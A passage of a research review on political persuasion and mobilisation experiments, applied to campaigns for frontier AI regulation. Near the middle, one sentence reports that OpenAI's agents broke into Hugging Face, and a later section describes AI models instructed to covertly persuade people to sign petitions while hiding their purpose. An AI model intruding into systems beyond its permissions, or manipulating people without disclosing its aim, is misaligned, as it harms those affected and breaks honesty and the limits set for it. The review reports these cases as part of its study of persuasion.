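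Campaigners who start with jobs need concern to spread from near harms to distant ones. Hoes and Gilardi's results hint that it can spread in the opposite direction. In February, headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could also cause immediate harm, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general. The effect was weaker in June.

Even widespread worry about jobs may not turn AI into a political issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies, although many people expect it to transform labour markets. *UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults, found that its British participants already had strong and largely protective views on AI. When most people favour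 regulation before a campaign begins, a message can do little to raise support, but it can do more to change which rules people ask for and whether they ask at all.

Researchers could randomly assign people to read a message about AI risks to do with jobs, children, weapons or extinction, or to read no message, and then invite them all to write to a lawmaker in their own words. They could count the letters from each group to see which message mobilises people, and read them to see how many ask for tests of the most capable models.

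## Experiments on cues from leaders

The message experiments varied what people read about AI. Researchers can also vary who takes a position, because people who know little about a subject may adopt the view of someone they trust. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a position taken by a politician, expert, executive or other public figure that people use to form their own view. Most experiments on elite cues deal with wages, taxes or welfare, and very few with AI.

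### Letters from eight legislators

Politicians usually argue for a position when they announce it, so if voters then adopt it, it is hard to know whether they followed the politician or the argument. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, separated these two influences by working with eight Democratic state legislators from a Midwestern state. For each legislator, they picked four positions likely to be unpopular in the district and asked registered voters there about them. The legislators then sent letters on official letterhead to voters who disagreed or had no opinion. A week later, interviewers phoned the voters with a seemingly unrelated survey.

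One legislator took part in 2013. A random selection of his constituents got a letter, and they were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue than those who got nothing. In 2014 the other seven took positions on 17 issues, including the minimum wage and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. This time every voter got a letter. Some letters took no position, some stated a position with a sentence or two of general approval, and some added detailed arguments.

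Compared with the letter that took no position, the brief letter reduced disagreement with the legislator by 7.1 points and the detailed letter by 3.5. The difference between the two could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the detailed letter's arguments helped. Broockman and Butler concluded that voters often defer to politicians' judgment. They accept that some voters may have skipped the arguments, in which case the arguments might still have persuaded those who read them.

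The letters did not make the legislators less popular either. Among voters who had opposed the position, Broockman and Butler could rule out a fall in approval of more than about 3 points on a 100-point scale. This should reassure a lawmaker who favours safety tests for frontier AI but fears a backlash, though none of the eight legislators faced an opponent's advertisements about the letter.

These effects are small partly because many voters took no notice of the leader's position. The brief letter moved opinion by an average of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, but it raised the share of voters who could identify their legislator's position by only 11 percentage points. If it worked only on the voters who learned the position from it, they moved by about 36 points on average. That estimate is probably too high, since a letter can also sway someone who had already guessed the legislator's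 view. It's unclear how long the effect lasted, and only 41% of the voters in the larger experiment answered the second survey.

### Trump on both sides of an issue

Most voters share much of their party leader's ideology, so when they agree with the leader they may just be following their own principles. Because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use his real statements to test whether his supporters would follow him or their own principles.

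Researchers randomly split 1,300 Americans into three groups, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*. One group answered questions on issues such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage with no mention of Trump. Another first read that he had taken the liberal position, and the third read that he had taken the conservative one. Many people moved towards the position they were told Trump held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, even when that position was liberal.

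People who knew little about politics were also among the most likely to follow a leader's cue. That matters for AI, which is new and technical. But Barber and Pope measured knowledge of politics in general, and someone who knows a lot about politics may know nothing about frontier AI.

Low salience might also make people easier to lead. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people in 2018 how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Some weeks later they asked the same people for their positions on the issues, and randomly added a liberal or conservative statement from Trump to some of the questions. They scored opposition to a liberal policy as −1 and support as +1.

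When Trump took the liberal position, Republicans who did not care about the issue at all moved 0.32 towards it, as if 16 in every 100 had switched from opposition to support. Those who cared very much moved only 0.22. When he took the conservative position, Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 towards it, while those who did not care at all moved 0.06, which could easily be chance. So caring about an issue made Republicans less responsive to Trump when he opposed their party's usual position and more responsive when he supported it. The figures for people who did not care are rough, because participants gave that answer only 3% of the time.

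### Followers with something to lose

Two studies from Denmark suggest that people follow their leaders, at least partly, even when their own money is involved.

In 2010 and 2011, major Danish parties, including the prime minister's, unexpectedly proposed halving a widely used unemployment insurance programme and abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) draws on repeated surveys of the same people before and after these proposals. Supporters of these parties moved about 15 percentage points towards the cuts, compared with similar people whose party had not changed its position. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. People were not randomly assigned to parties, so something else could have moved one party's voters. But for one of the reforms, less than two months separated the surveys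 before and after, which left little time for other causes.

The same researchers, Slothuus and Bisgaard, ran the experiment in *Party over Pocketbook?* (2021) during a 2018 pay dispute between Danish public employees and the local governments that employed them. The employers were threatening to lock out 250,000 workers, and their organisation had just replaced a chairman from the centre-right Liberals with a Social Democrat. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell public employees that a politician from either party was on the employers' side.

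Social Democratic employees who read nothing about parties scored 80 out of 100 for support of the unions' demands. Those who read that their own party backed the employers scored 72, and those who read that the Liberals backed the employers scored 84. The effects on Liberal employees were smaller. For comparison, Slothuus and Bisgaard cite an experiment on 48 issues by Clifford, Leeper and Rainey. Learning the party's position made people about 8 points more likely to agree with it, but only about 3 points on issues where most people already knew the position.

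However, hardly any of the employees changed sides. The cue mostly affected people with the strongest demands. Among Social Democrats who read that the Liberals backed the employers, 32% gave the unions the strongest or nearly the strongest possible support, compared with 9% of those whose cue came from their own party.

One possible reason voters changed sides in 2010 and 2011 but not in 2018 is that everyone in the later experiment worked in the public sector, while many supporters of the earlier cuts may never have expected to claim the benefits. If so, citizens without a direct stake in AI regulation should be easier for a leader to win over completely, and easier to lose. But this is a guess based on two different studies, and within the 2018 experiment the cue had about the same effect on employees who expected the outcome to affect their finances as on those who did not.

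### Arguments when the leader disagrees

If voters simply followed their party's leader, a campaign the leader opposed would have little hope of persuading them. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether voters do this, using 48 messages on 24 policy issues. The messages contained arguments and evidence, and some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view.

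The messages persuaded participants about equally whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand explains that people treated the argument and the leader's position as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the data and got the same main results.

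The argument doesn't cancel the leader's influence, though. Suppose that half of Republicans support a rule on frontier AI, that a good argument raises support by 5 points, and that hearing of Trump's opposition lowers it by 10. Support among Republicans who encounter both would be 45%, which is higher than the 40% expected without the argument but still 5 points below where the campaign started. Leaders may also have a larger effect outside the experiment, because partisan media usually add talking points that the experiment left out.

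These results seem to clash with those from the legislators' letters, in which detailed arguments made no difference. One explanation is that people taking a survey have agreed to read what is on the screen, while people who receive a letter can throw it away unread. Campaigners who rely on arguments therefore need an audience willing to read them, and most of the public hasn't agreed to do so.

The choice of messenger can also backfire. *Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic in which partisan endorsers often lowered intentions to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and rarely polarised people. This suggests scientists would be better messengers on AI than politicians, but many AI experts work for AI companies, whereas public health officials don't usually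 work for vaccine makers.

Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, may be a closer comparison because it is also a new technology that few people understand. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, people rated their support from 0 to 10. Republicans averaged 3.85 when the messenger shared their party and 3.48 when the messenger came from the other party. For Democrats, the averages were 5.95 and 5.54. Trust in the messenger rose about three times as much as support did, so a campaign that finds a trusted spokesperson shouldn't expect an equal gain in support for its policy.

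### What voters thought of five quotations about AI

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 people by the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that wants states to remain free to regulate AI. The institute showed voters statements by five public figures.

| Speaker | What the quotation said | Voters who agreed |
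|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

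Voters did not know which of the five had made each statement, so the survey measured the appeal of the words and does not show that the Pope is the most persuasive. If the names had been visible, agreement would have reflected the appeal of both the speaker and the content. To separate the two, researchers would need to show everyone the same sentence and randomly attribute it to the Pope, Altman or nobody.

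Some of the sentences are also easier to agree with than others. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and an AI executive could endorse the Pope's sentence without changing a product. Hawley makes the stronger claim that AI is undermining America, so 44% agreement with him is arguably more striking than 60% with the Pope. Andreessen's statement divided people almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing.

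Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment to test whether a politician's position on AI changes what voters think of them. Each participant considered one congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Both Trump voters and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, but Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana turned against those candidates.

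People who learn only a candidate's party and one policy have little else to go on, while the constituents who got letters in Broockman and Butler's experiment already had other reasons to like or dislike their legislator. This may explain why the result looks inconsistent with Broockman and Butler's finding that legislators lost no support for taking unpopular positions. Toscano and Stone themselves advise readers to take reported changes of vote "with a grain of salt".

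### The widening gap over AI companies

If voters follow party leaders on AI, Republicans' and Democrats' opinions should have diverged after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and promoted deregulation and rapid expansion. Their opinions of AI companies did diverge. In the Axios Harris Poll, which measures the reputations of well-known American companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps in the same direction.

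Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Republicans who followed his lead would have come to think less of Anthropic and more of its competitors, which fits the figures. But there is no earlier score for Anthropic to show whether Republicans changed their minds about it.

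The gap over OpenAI could have other explanations. Democrats may have reacted to the company's turn towards profit, or to worries about work, since 40% of them expected AI to harm their job opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Some people may have changed party, which would alter each party's average even if nobody changed their mind about OpenAI. Democrats could also have turned against the companies because Trump favoured them, which would be a response to the other party's leader rather than their own. The Danish researchers could rule out more of these possibilities because they interviewed the same people before and after the parties changed position.

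Majorities of both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they wanted more AI regulation, so a partisan gap in views of companies does not imply one in views of regulation. But when the centre asked people to compare Harris with Trump on AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the comparison, but it is still large. People who have no firm view of AI policy can still use their view of Trump to answer a question about it.

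### How AI bills became partisan

Voters can only follow their party on AI once its politicians have taken a side. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how politicians take sides in American state legislatures. They surveyed 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and examined how four laws passed.

At that time 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about how to regulate it: 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred something looser. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey took part, so the percentages are rough, but the debates over the bills show a similar pattern.

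| Bill | Centre of the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Letting the public inspect it | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: an amendment to that law | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Along party lines |
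| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | Bipartisan |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement after objections and argued that people at least needed to see inside the "black box". Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a new issue can become partisan because of how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area they attach it to. Bills that centred on racial justice divided the parties because the parties already disagreed about it.

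Witnesses also mattered. In the Colorado insurance debate, civil rights and consumer groups faced insurers and chambers of commerce, and no academics testified. In the facial recognition debate a year later, six academics supported the restrictions and only two industry witnesses opposed them. Companies that insure bail stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants, and their trade association helped write the Idaho bill.

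None of these laws dealt with frontier AI, and the researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they could have missed disputes that killed other bills. Still, their argument suggests where a frontier AI bill might run into trouble. Neither party has traditionally owned the issue of losing control of an AI system. Creating a powerful federal regulator is much closer to an old dispute about the size of government, and Republican legislators were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's AI expertise and capacity. A campaign could therefore raise a problem that worries both parties and still divide them over the solution it proposes.

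### Warnings from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

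Trump, by contrast, had rejected guardrails by 14 September, according to Axios, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Associated Press reported that he vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, though he also signed a voluntary accord with technology executives on internal controls and outside auditors.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the effect of these statements, or a poll of the same people before and after them. Gallup's monthly question about the country's main problem is a poor substitute, because some of September's respondents may have answered before Amodei's essay appeared. The public had also learned that summer that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so even a clear rise in mentions of AI would have more than one possible cause.

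The studies of Trump and the Danish parties provide little evidence about Amodei's influence, because he leads no party. His influence probably depends more on whether people think he loses something by giving the warning. Trump's statements are much closer to what researchers have tested. Opposing regulation is a conventional position for a Republican, and in Barber and Pope's experiment, conservative statements from Trump mainly moved Republicans who already cared about the issue. If the same is true of AI regulation, most Republicans may ignore him on it for now, and he could become more influential as they start to care.

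Republican voters also get conflicting messages from their own party's leaders. Hawley attacks AI as a threat to workers, while Trump promises not to slow it down. Barber and Pope cite a 2020 study by Agadjanian in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the effect of its cues. Campaigners who want to keep Republican voters may therefore gain more from one prominent Republican who breaks with Trump than from another Democrat who agrees with the campaign.

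### Agreeing with a leader and acting for one

Almost all the outcomes in these experiments are opinions or intentions. The constituents who adopted their legislator's view told an interviewer that they agreed with it, and the public employees in Denmark filled in a questionnaire. The COVID-19 researchers recorded whether people intended to get vaccinated.

Deference to leaders may even discourage action. Someone who thinks politicians or AI executives know best could reasonably leave the problem to them, particularly after hearing that several company heads have agreed to act. Leaders who want help have to ask for it, and the legislators took positions in their letters but did not ask anyone to write, donate or march.

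Leaders can sometimes affect behaviour too. In two randomised field experiments, direct contact with a sitting politician influenced constituents' later voting as well as their opinions. But this may not mean that leaders can get people to write to lawmakers about AI, because many of those constituents would have voted anyway, while most people have never considered writing to a lawmaker about AI.

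For a campaign on AI regulation, winning over more people may also be less useful than getting existing supporters to act. Based on the Annenberg survey, 6,500 of every 10,000 American adults already think the government has done too little. If a leader's endorsement won over 4.5% of the other 3,500, about the gain in agreement from the legislators' brief letter, the campaign would have 158 new supporters. If 2% of them wrote to a lawmaker, the endorsement would produce three more letters. If the same leader instead persuaded one more in every hundred existing supporters to write, there would be 65 more.

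## Experiments that counted signatures and donations

People who tell an interviewer that they would act on AI may or may not do it, so a few research teams have measured action directly by giving participants a real petition to sign, a letter to send or money to give away. Only one of the experiments below was about AI policy, and it dealt with jobs.

### Three speeches about AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each participant to read one of three political speeches or, in the control group, none. The researchers wrote the speeches themselves and presented them as fictitious so that nobody would attribute them to a real politician.

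The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse working conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both to promote automation and AI and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before they could continue.

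All participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. Next they saw three petitions on Change.org, each making the same case as one of the speeches. They could say they would sign one, or decline. Anyone who picked a petition got a link to it on the last page of the survey.

In the control group, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The table shows how much each speech changed those figures.

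| Speech | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |

Only two of the three political speeches about AI made people less willing to act, although the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, could suggest that any such speech does. The optimistic speech told people that their fears were misplaced, so it is unsurprising that fewer were willing to sign a petition afterwards, mostly the one for protecting workers. The balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition. It lowered willingness to sign the workers' petition by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

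Of the three speeches, the pessimistic one is closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say. Its true effect on willingness to sign was probably between a fall of 1.7 percentage points and a rise of 3.3. The experiment therefore gives little reason to fear that a warning will backfire, but no evidence that it will mobilise people. The speech persuaded about 7 people in 100 that politicians should act, but hardly any of them seem to have become willing to sign.

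Willingness also fell most clearly in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered it by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy it fell by 1 to 3 points, and none of these decreases was significant on its own. Americans were in the last weeks of a presidential campaign and may have been tired of political speeches, but the differences between the countries could also be due to chance.

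The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among participants over 65, most of whom presumably had no job to lose, but made no difference to the total among blue-collar workers, who arguably had more to lose. Battiston and colleagues looked at twelve such groups, so one or two striking results would be likely even if the speech affected everyone equally. Still, the pattern fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which older people with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs.

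About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey. By then the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. With roughly 750 people per group, the researchers would probably have noticed if the full original effect of 6.7 points had lasted, but they could have missed an effect half that size. Between the surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed, and either event could have made people forget a short speech.

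Neither the speeches nor the petitions mentioned weapons, loss of control or any other frontier AI risk. The experiment therefore shows how people react to politicians who talk about AI and work, so a speech about catastrophe might be more or less effective.

### From agreement to signature

The most useful result for campaigners is the gap between intending to sign a petition and signing it. Participants said whether they would sign a particular petition and then had the chance to sign it, so the survey measures this gap without comparing speeches.

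| Step | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 11,418 | 100% |
| Wanted policymakers to intervene | about 7,560 | 66% |
| Said they would sign a petition | about 4,900 | 43% |
| Signed | 320 | 3% |

Roughly one in fifteen of those who said they would sign went on to do it. (The second and third rows overlap only partly, because someone who opposed intervention could still choose the optimistic petition.)

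Some of the people who didn't sign probably never meant to, since choosing a petition in a survey takes one click and pleases whoever is asking. Others may have meant to sign but lost interest, because the link came only after more questions, when they had finished the work they were being paid for. Battiston and colleagues wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company did not allow it. Signing on a public website also meant giving up the anonymity that the survey had promised. The researchers added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country beforehand so that no real signatory would stand out.

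The gap differed between petitions, which makes it hard to correct for. In the control group, 17% said they would sign the petition to protect workers, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Of the 320 people who signed, however, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the workers' petition and 12% the optimistic one. A campaigner relying on stated intentions would therefore have wrongly expected the workers' petition to get slightly more signatures than the balanced one. If willingness in the whole sample was close to that in the control group, about 9% of the people who said they would sign the balanced petition did so, compared with 6% for the workers' petition and 3% for the optimistic one.

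Suppose a campaign reaches 10,000 people who behave like this sample. About 6,600 want intervention, 4,300 say they will sign, and 280 sign. A speech as persuasive as the pessimistic one would add 670 people who want intervention. If they were as likely to sign as the others, the campaign would gain 28 signatures. Now suppose the campaign changes nobody's mind but puts the link in front of people at the right moment, so that one in ten of the willing sign instead of one in fifteen. It would gain 150 signatures, more than five times as many. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

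Battiston and colleagues could not tell which speech each of the 320 signatories had read. Even if they could, there were too few signatures to reveal much about the speeches' effects. Four equal groups would have produced about 80 signatures each, and two such groups can easily differ by 25 by chance. A speech would have had to raise or lower signing by about a third for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. For these reasons, the paper's claims about mobilisation rest on what people said they would do.

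The researchers also scale the 3% up to whole populations, which gives 6.8 million signatures in the United States. To get that many, a campaign would have to pay every American to answer questions on the subject for about fifteen minutes and then show each of them the petitions, which no campaign can do.

### Conversations that asked for a signature

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on signing. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants typed back and forth with an AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the model to persuade the participant to sign a particular petition without revealing this purpose. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial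 sweeteners.

Afterwards everyone could sign. The petitions were real, and the researchers counted only people who entered their name and email address on the signing page, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed the button.

The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also led participants to give about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. When offered the chance to send money they had raised for the organisation to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation. They also clicked a button slightly more often in a dull task that earned money for the organisation, though that result depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

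Several things could explain why these effects are so much larger than any in the survey about jobs. In a speech, a politician makes the case once, whereas the AI model asked for a signature, answered the person's objections and asked again. The petition also appeared straight after the conversation, without a long wait for a link. The countries and causes differed too, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

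None of the ten petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues used across the two experiments was about frontier AI. The closest in subject was a petition against facial recognition, sponsored by the civil liberties group Liberty, which concerned surveillance by an AI technology rather than loss of control over it. The closest in scale was the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's petition on the risk of nuclear war, which appeared only in the first experiment. The others concerned banks and the climate, voting reform, mother pigs, asylum seekers, trees, child poverty, disabled children and inequality.

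This list is more encouraging for AI campaigners than it looks. The effects were fairly similar across petitions, even though hardly anyone in the sample can have had a direct stake in causes such as pig welfare or asylum seekers' right to work. People evidently don't need a direct stake to sign a petition, at least when they are asked persuasively and signing takes a minute.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

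Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how far each version of the conversation changed people's opinion of the petition. They found little relation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, although the two should rise together if persuasion leads to action. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the second, which tested eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

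These correlations rest on only eight strategies, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The finding does not show that opinions are irrelevant to action, since the conversations raised both on average. But the researchers found no sign that the most convincing version was also the most mobilising one.

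In the second experiment, giving people facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions. It was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it most, by 23.7 points.

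Opinions also moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. The researchers checked whether this was only because supporters had no room left on the opinion scale, and concluded that it wasn't. Someone who already agrees that pigs suffer doesn't learn much from another fact about pigs. In the earlier formula, pB + D > C, that person already accepts the benefit B, but a conversation can still lower C by making signing feel easier or raise D by making it more satisfying.

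Since most Americans already want more AI regulation, this suggests that a campaign for it should spend less effort explaining the danger to supporters and more asking them for something specific. It also casts doubt on using opinion tests to choose messages. Messages about extinction ranked last in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues and by Social Change Lab, but neither group counted signatures.

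### Seventeen ways to ask for climate action

Climate change resembles frontier AI risk in that the harm is spread over everyone and no single person's effort makes a visible difference. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 short exercises designed to get people to act on climate change. A megastudy is an experiment that compares many interventions at once on the same outcomes. This one had 31,324 American participants, and the control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots.

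All participants then had several opportunities to help. The behaviour of the control group shows again how much depends on what researchers count.

| Action | Control group | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Support candidates who favour climate action | 68% | A commitment |
| Go on climate marches | 65% | A commitment |
| Give away some of a $10 bonus | 49% | A choice, with real money for 100 participants |
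| Write to a representative | 41% | A text, which the researchers delivered |
| Sign up for a climate group's newsletter | 22% | The participant's word |
| Sign a petition | 19% | The participant's word |
| Share a video | 16% | A stated willingness |

The figure for climate marches can't be taken at face value, because 65% of American adults is well over 150 million people.

Even the observed actions were less demanding than they sound. The researchers counted any text of at least ten characters as a letter if it expressed a clear opinion on climate change, even a dismissive one. This probably helps explain why more people "wrote to a representative" than signed a petition. The donations were real for only 100 randomly chosen participants out of more than 31,000, so giving away the whole $10 cost a participant about three cents on average, although the instructions did not include the number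 of participants.

The most consistently effective exercise in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* combined the ideas that collective action works and that it feels good. Participants answered questions such as whether a march or a letter can help fight climate change, and then read that it can. They learned that the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, had helped advance climate policy. They also recalled or imagined making friends through climate action.

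The exercise targeted two terms in the formula, p (the chance of making a difference) and D (the satisfaction of acting). It did not try to make the threat look worse. It raised an index of public advocacy by 10 points and an index of political advocacy by 6. Each index averages several outcomes, many of them commitments, so a 10-point rise does not mean that 10 more people in every 100 acted. In follow-up experiments, the two halves of the exercise worked better together than either did alone.

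Other exercises did better on the two actions the researchers observed. The share who wrote to a representative rose most, from 41% to about 47%, among people who read that protecting the environment is patriotic. People who read about keeping America's natural wonders pure and sacred gave away about 70 cents more of their $10 than the control group. That exercise also raised Republicans' scores on an index of financial advocacy, while most of the others had little effect on Republicans.

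One of the 17 was an elite cue. Participants watched videos of Joe Biden and the Republican senator Rob Portman discussing an infrastructure law that both had supported, and read that a bipartisan coalition of politicians and experts wanted citizens to join its call for climate action. This exercise did not rank first on any of the main outcomes. An appeal to Americans' guilt about their country's past emissions had no detectable effect on any of them. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Vlasceanu said she had long assumed that people need scaring into action, but that this doesn't work for collective action. Her conclusion is a little too broad, because the exercise that combined threats with solutions did less well than the best ones but did not test fear alone.

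The effects may not have lasted. Goldwert and colleagues invited all participants back after two weeks and found no difference between any exercise and the control group. But only about a quarter returned, too few to show whether a modest effect remained.

Another large climate experiment gives reason to doubt the donation result. According to a summary of *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the researchers gave 13,544 Americans either one of ten well-known messages or no message. Eight of the ten raised intentions to act politically, by up to 3.7 points, but none raised donations. A message about the scientific consensus increased belief in climate change by about 3 points and reduced donations by about 4. The messages with the largest effects on opinions and intentions raised no more money than the others, much as Hackenburg and colleagues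 found with signatures.

The two climate studies conflict on whether appeals to purity raise donations. In one, an exercise about sacred landscapes raised donations more than any of the other 16 exercises tested. In the other, a message on the same theme increased concern but did not raise donations. The exercise was longer and had participants write about their feelings, which might explain the difference. Chance probably also inflated the top result out of 17, so a second test would tend to show a smaller effect.

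An AI campaign that copied the most successful exercise would also have fewer successes to cite. Climate activists can point to a well-known movement and to a major law it helped pass, the Inflation Reduction Act. AI safety campaigners have only a few modest victories, and they would have to convince people that writing a letter works when few of them have seen it work.

### Paid attention and cheap actions

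All of these participants were paid to take surveys, so the researchers did not have to win their attention. The British experiments paid about £12 an hour, or £1.40 for a seven-minute conversation. At that rate, a hundred conversations would cost £140 and produce 13 to 20 extra signatures, at roughly £7 to £11 each. A campaign would not normally pay people to listen, so it would have to find another way to hold a stranger's attention for seven minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that holding attention matters more than the choice of arguments.

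Suppose a campaign emails 10,000 people a link to a similar conversation, and 1 in 100 stays to the end. If the conversation works as well on those 100 people as it did in the second experiment, the campaign gains about 20 signatures, or 0.2 percentage points across everyone it contacted. The people who stay might also be keen supporters who would have signed anyway, which would make the gain smaller. Campaigners who warn that AI could manipulate people might also object to using such conversations, because the models in the experiment concealed their purpose.

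In the climate study, participants' attention also ran out during the survey, and they did less and less as the requests went on. A campaign that wants people to write to a lawmaker should therefore ask for the letter before the newsletter and the video.

People in these experiments took some of the easiest actions available. Signing takes a minute and commits the signatory to nothing except receiving some emails. None of the researchers observed anyone phoning an office, travelling to a march or changing a vote. A conversation that persuades 20 more people in 100 to sign might not persuade any of them to spend a Saturday campaigning. A lawmaker who knows that seven minutes with a chatbot can persuade someone to sign on behalf of pigs, trees or asylum seekers also has little reason to treat a signature about AI as a sign of how someone will vote.

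## Field experiments on recruiting people to movements

In field experiments, researchers randomly assign which messages people get from a real campaign. Unlike paid surveys, most of these experiments have to reach people who are scrolling through Facebook or clearing their inboxes, and who lose nothing by ignoring a message.

### Telling people and asking them

*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports an experiment that used Extinction Rebellion's Facebook adverts for talks in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Extinction Rebellion is a climate movement known for disruptive protests. The adverts reached more than 350,000 users living within 30 kilometres of the three cities. Each user saw one of six versions, which paired either an instruction or a polite request with a picture of a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people. The instruction included the phrase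 "don't stand by idly".

The instruction got more clicks than the polite request, and it did best when paired with the flood picture. Pictures of protests, which Extinction Rebellion normally uses, were less effective, as were pictures of diverse people, included to attract people who don't look like typical activists. Focus groups had said beforehand that they preferred the polite request, according to *New insights on how climate movements can use social media to increase* (2026), a summary from the London School of Economics, where Shreedhar works. This is another reason to be wary of tests that ask people which message they find most compelling, such as Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages about AI.

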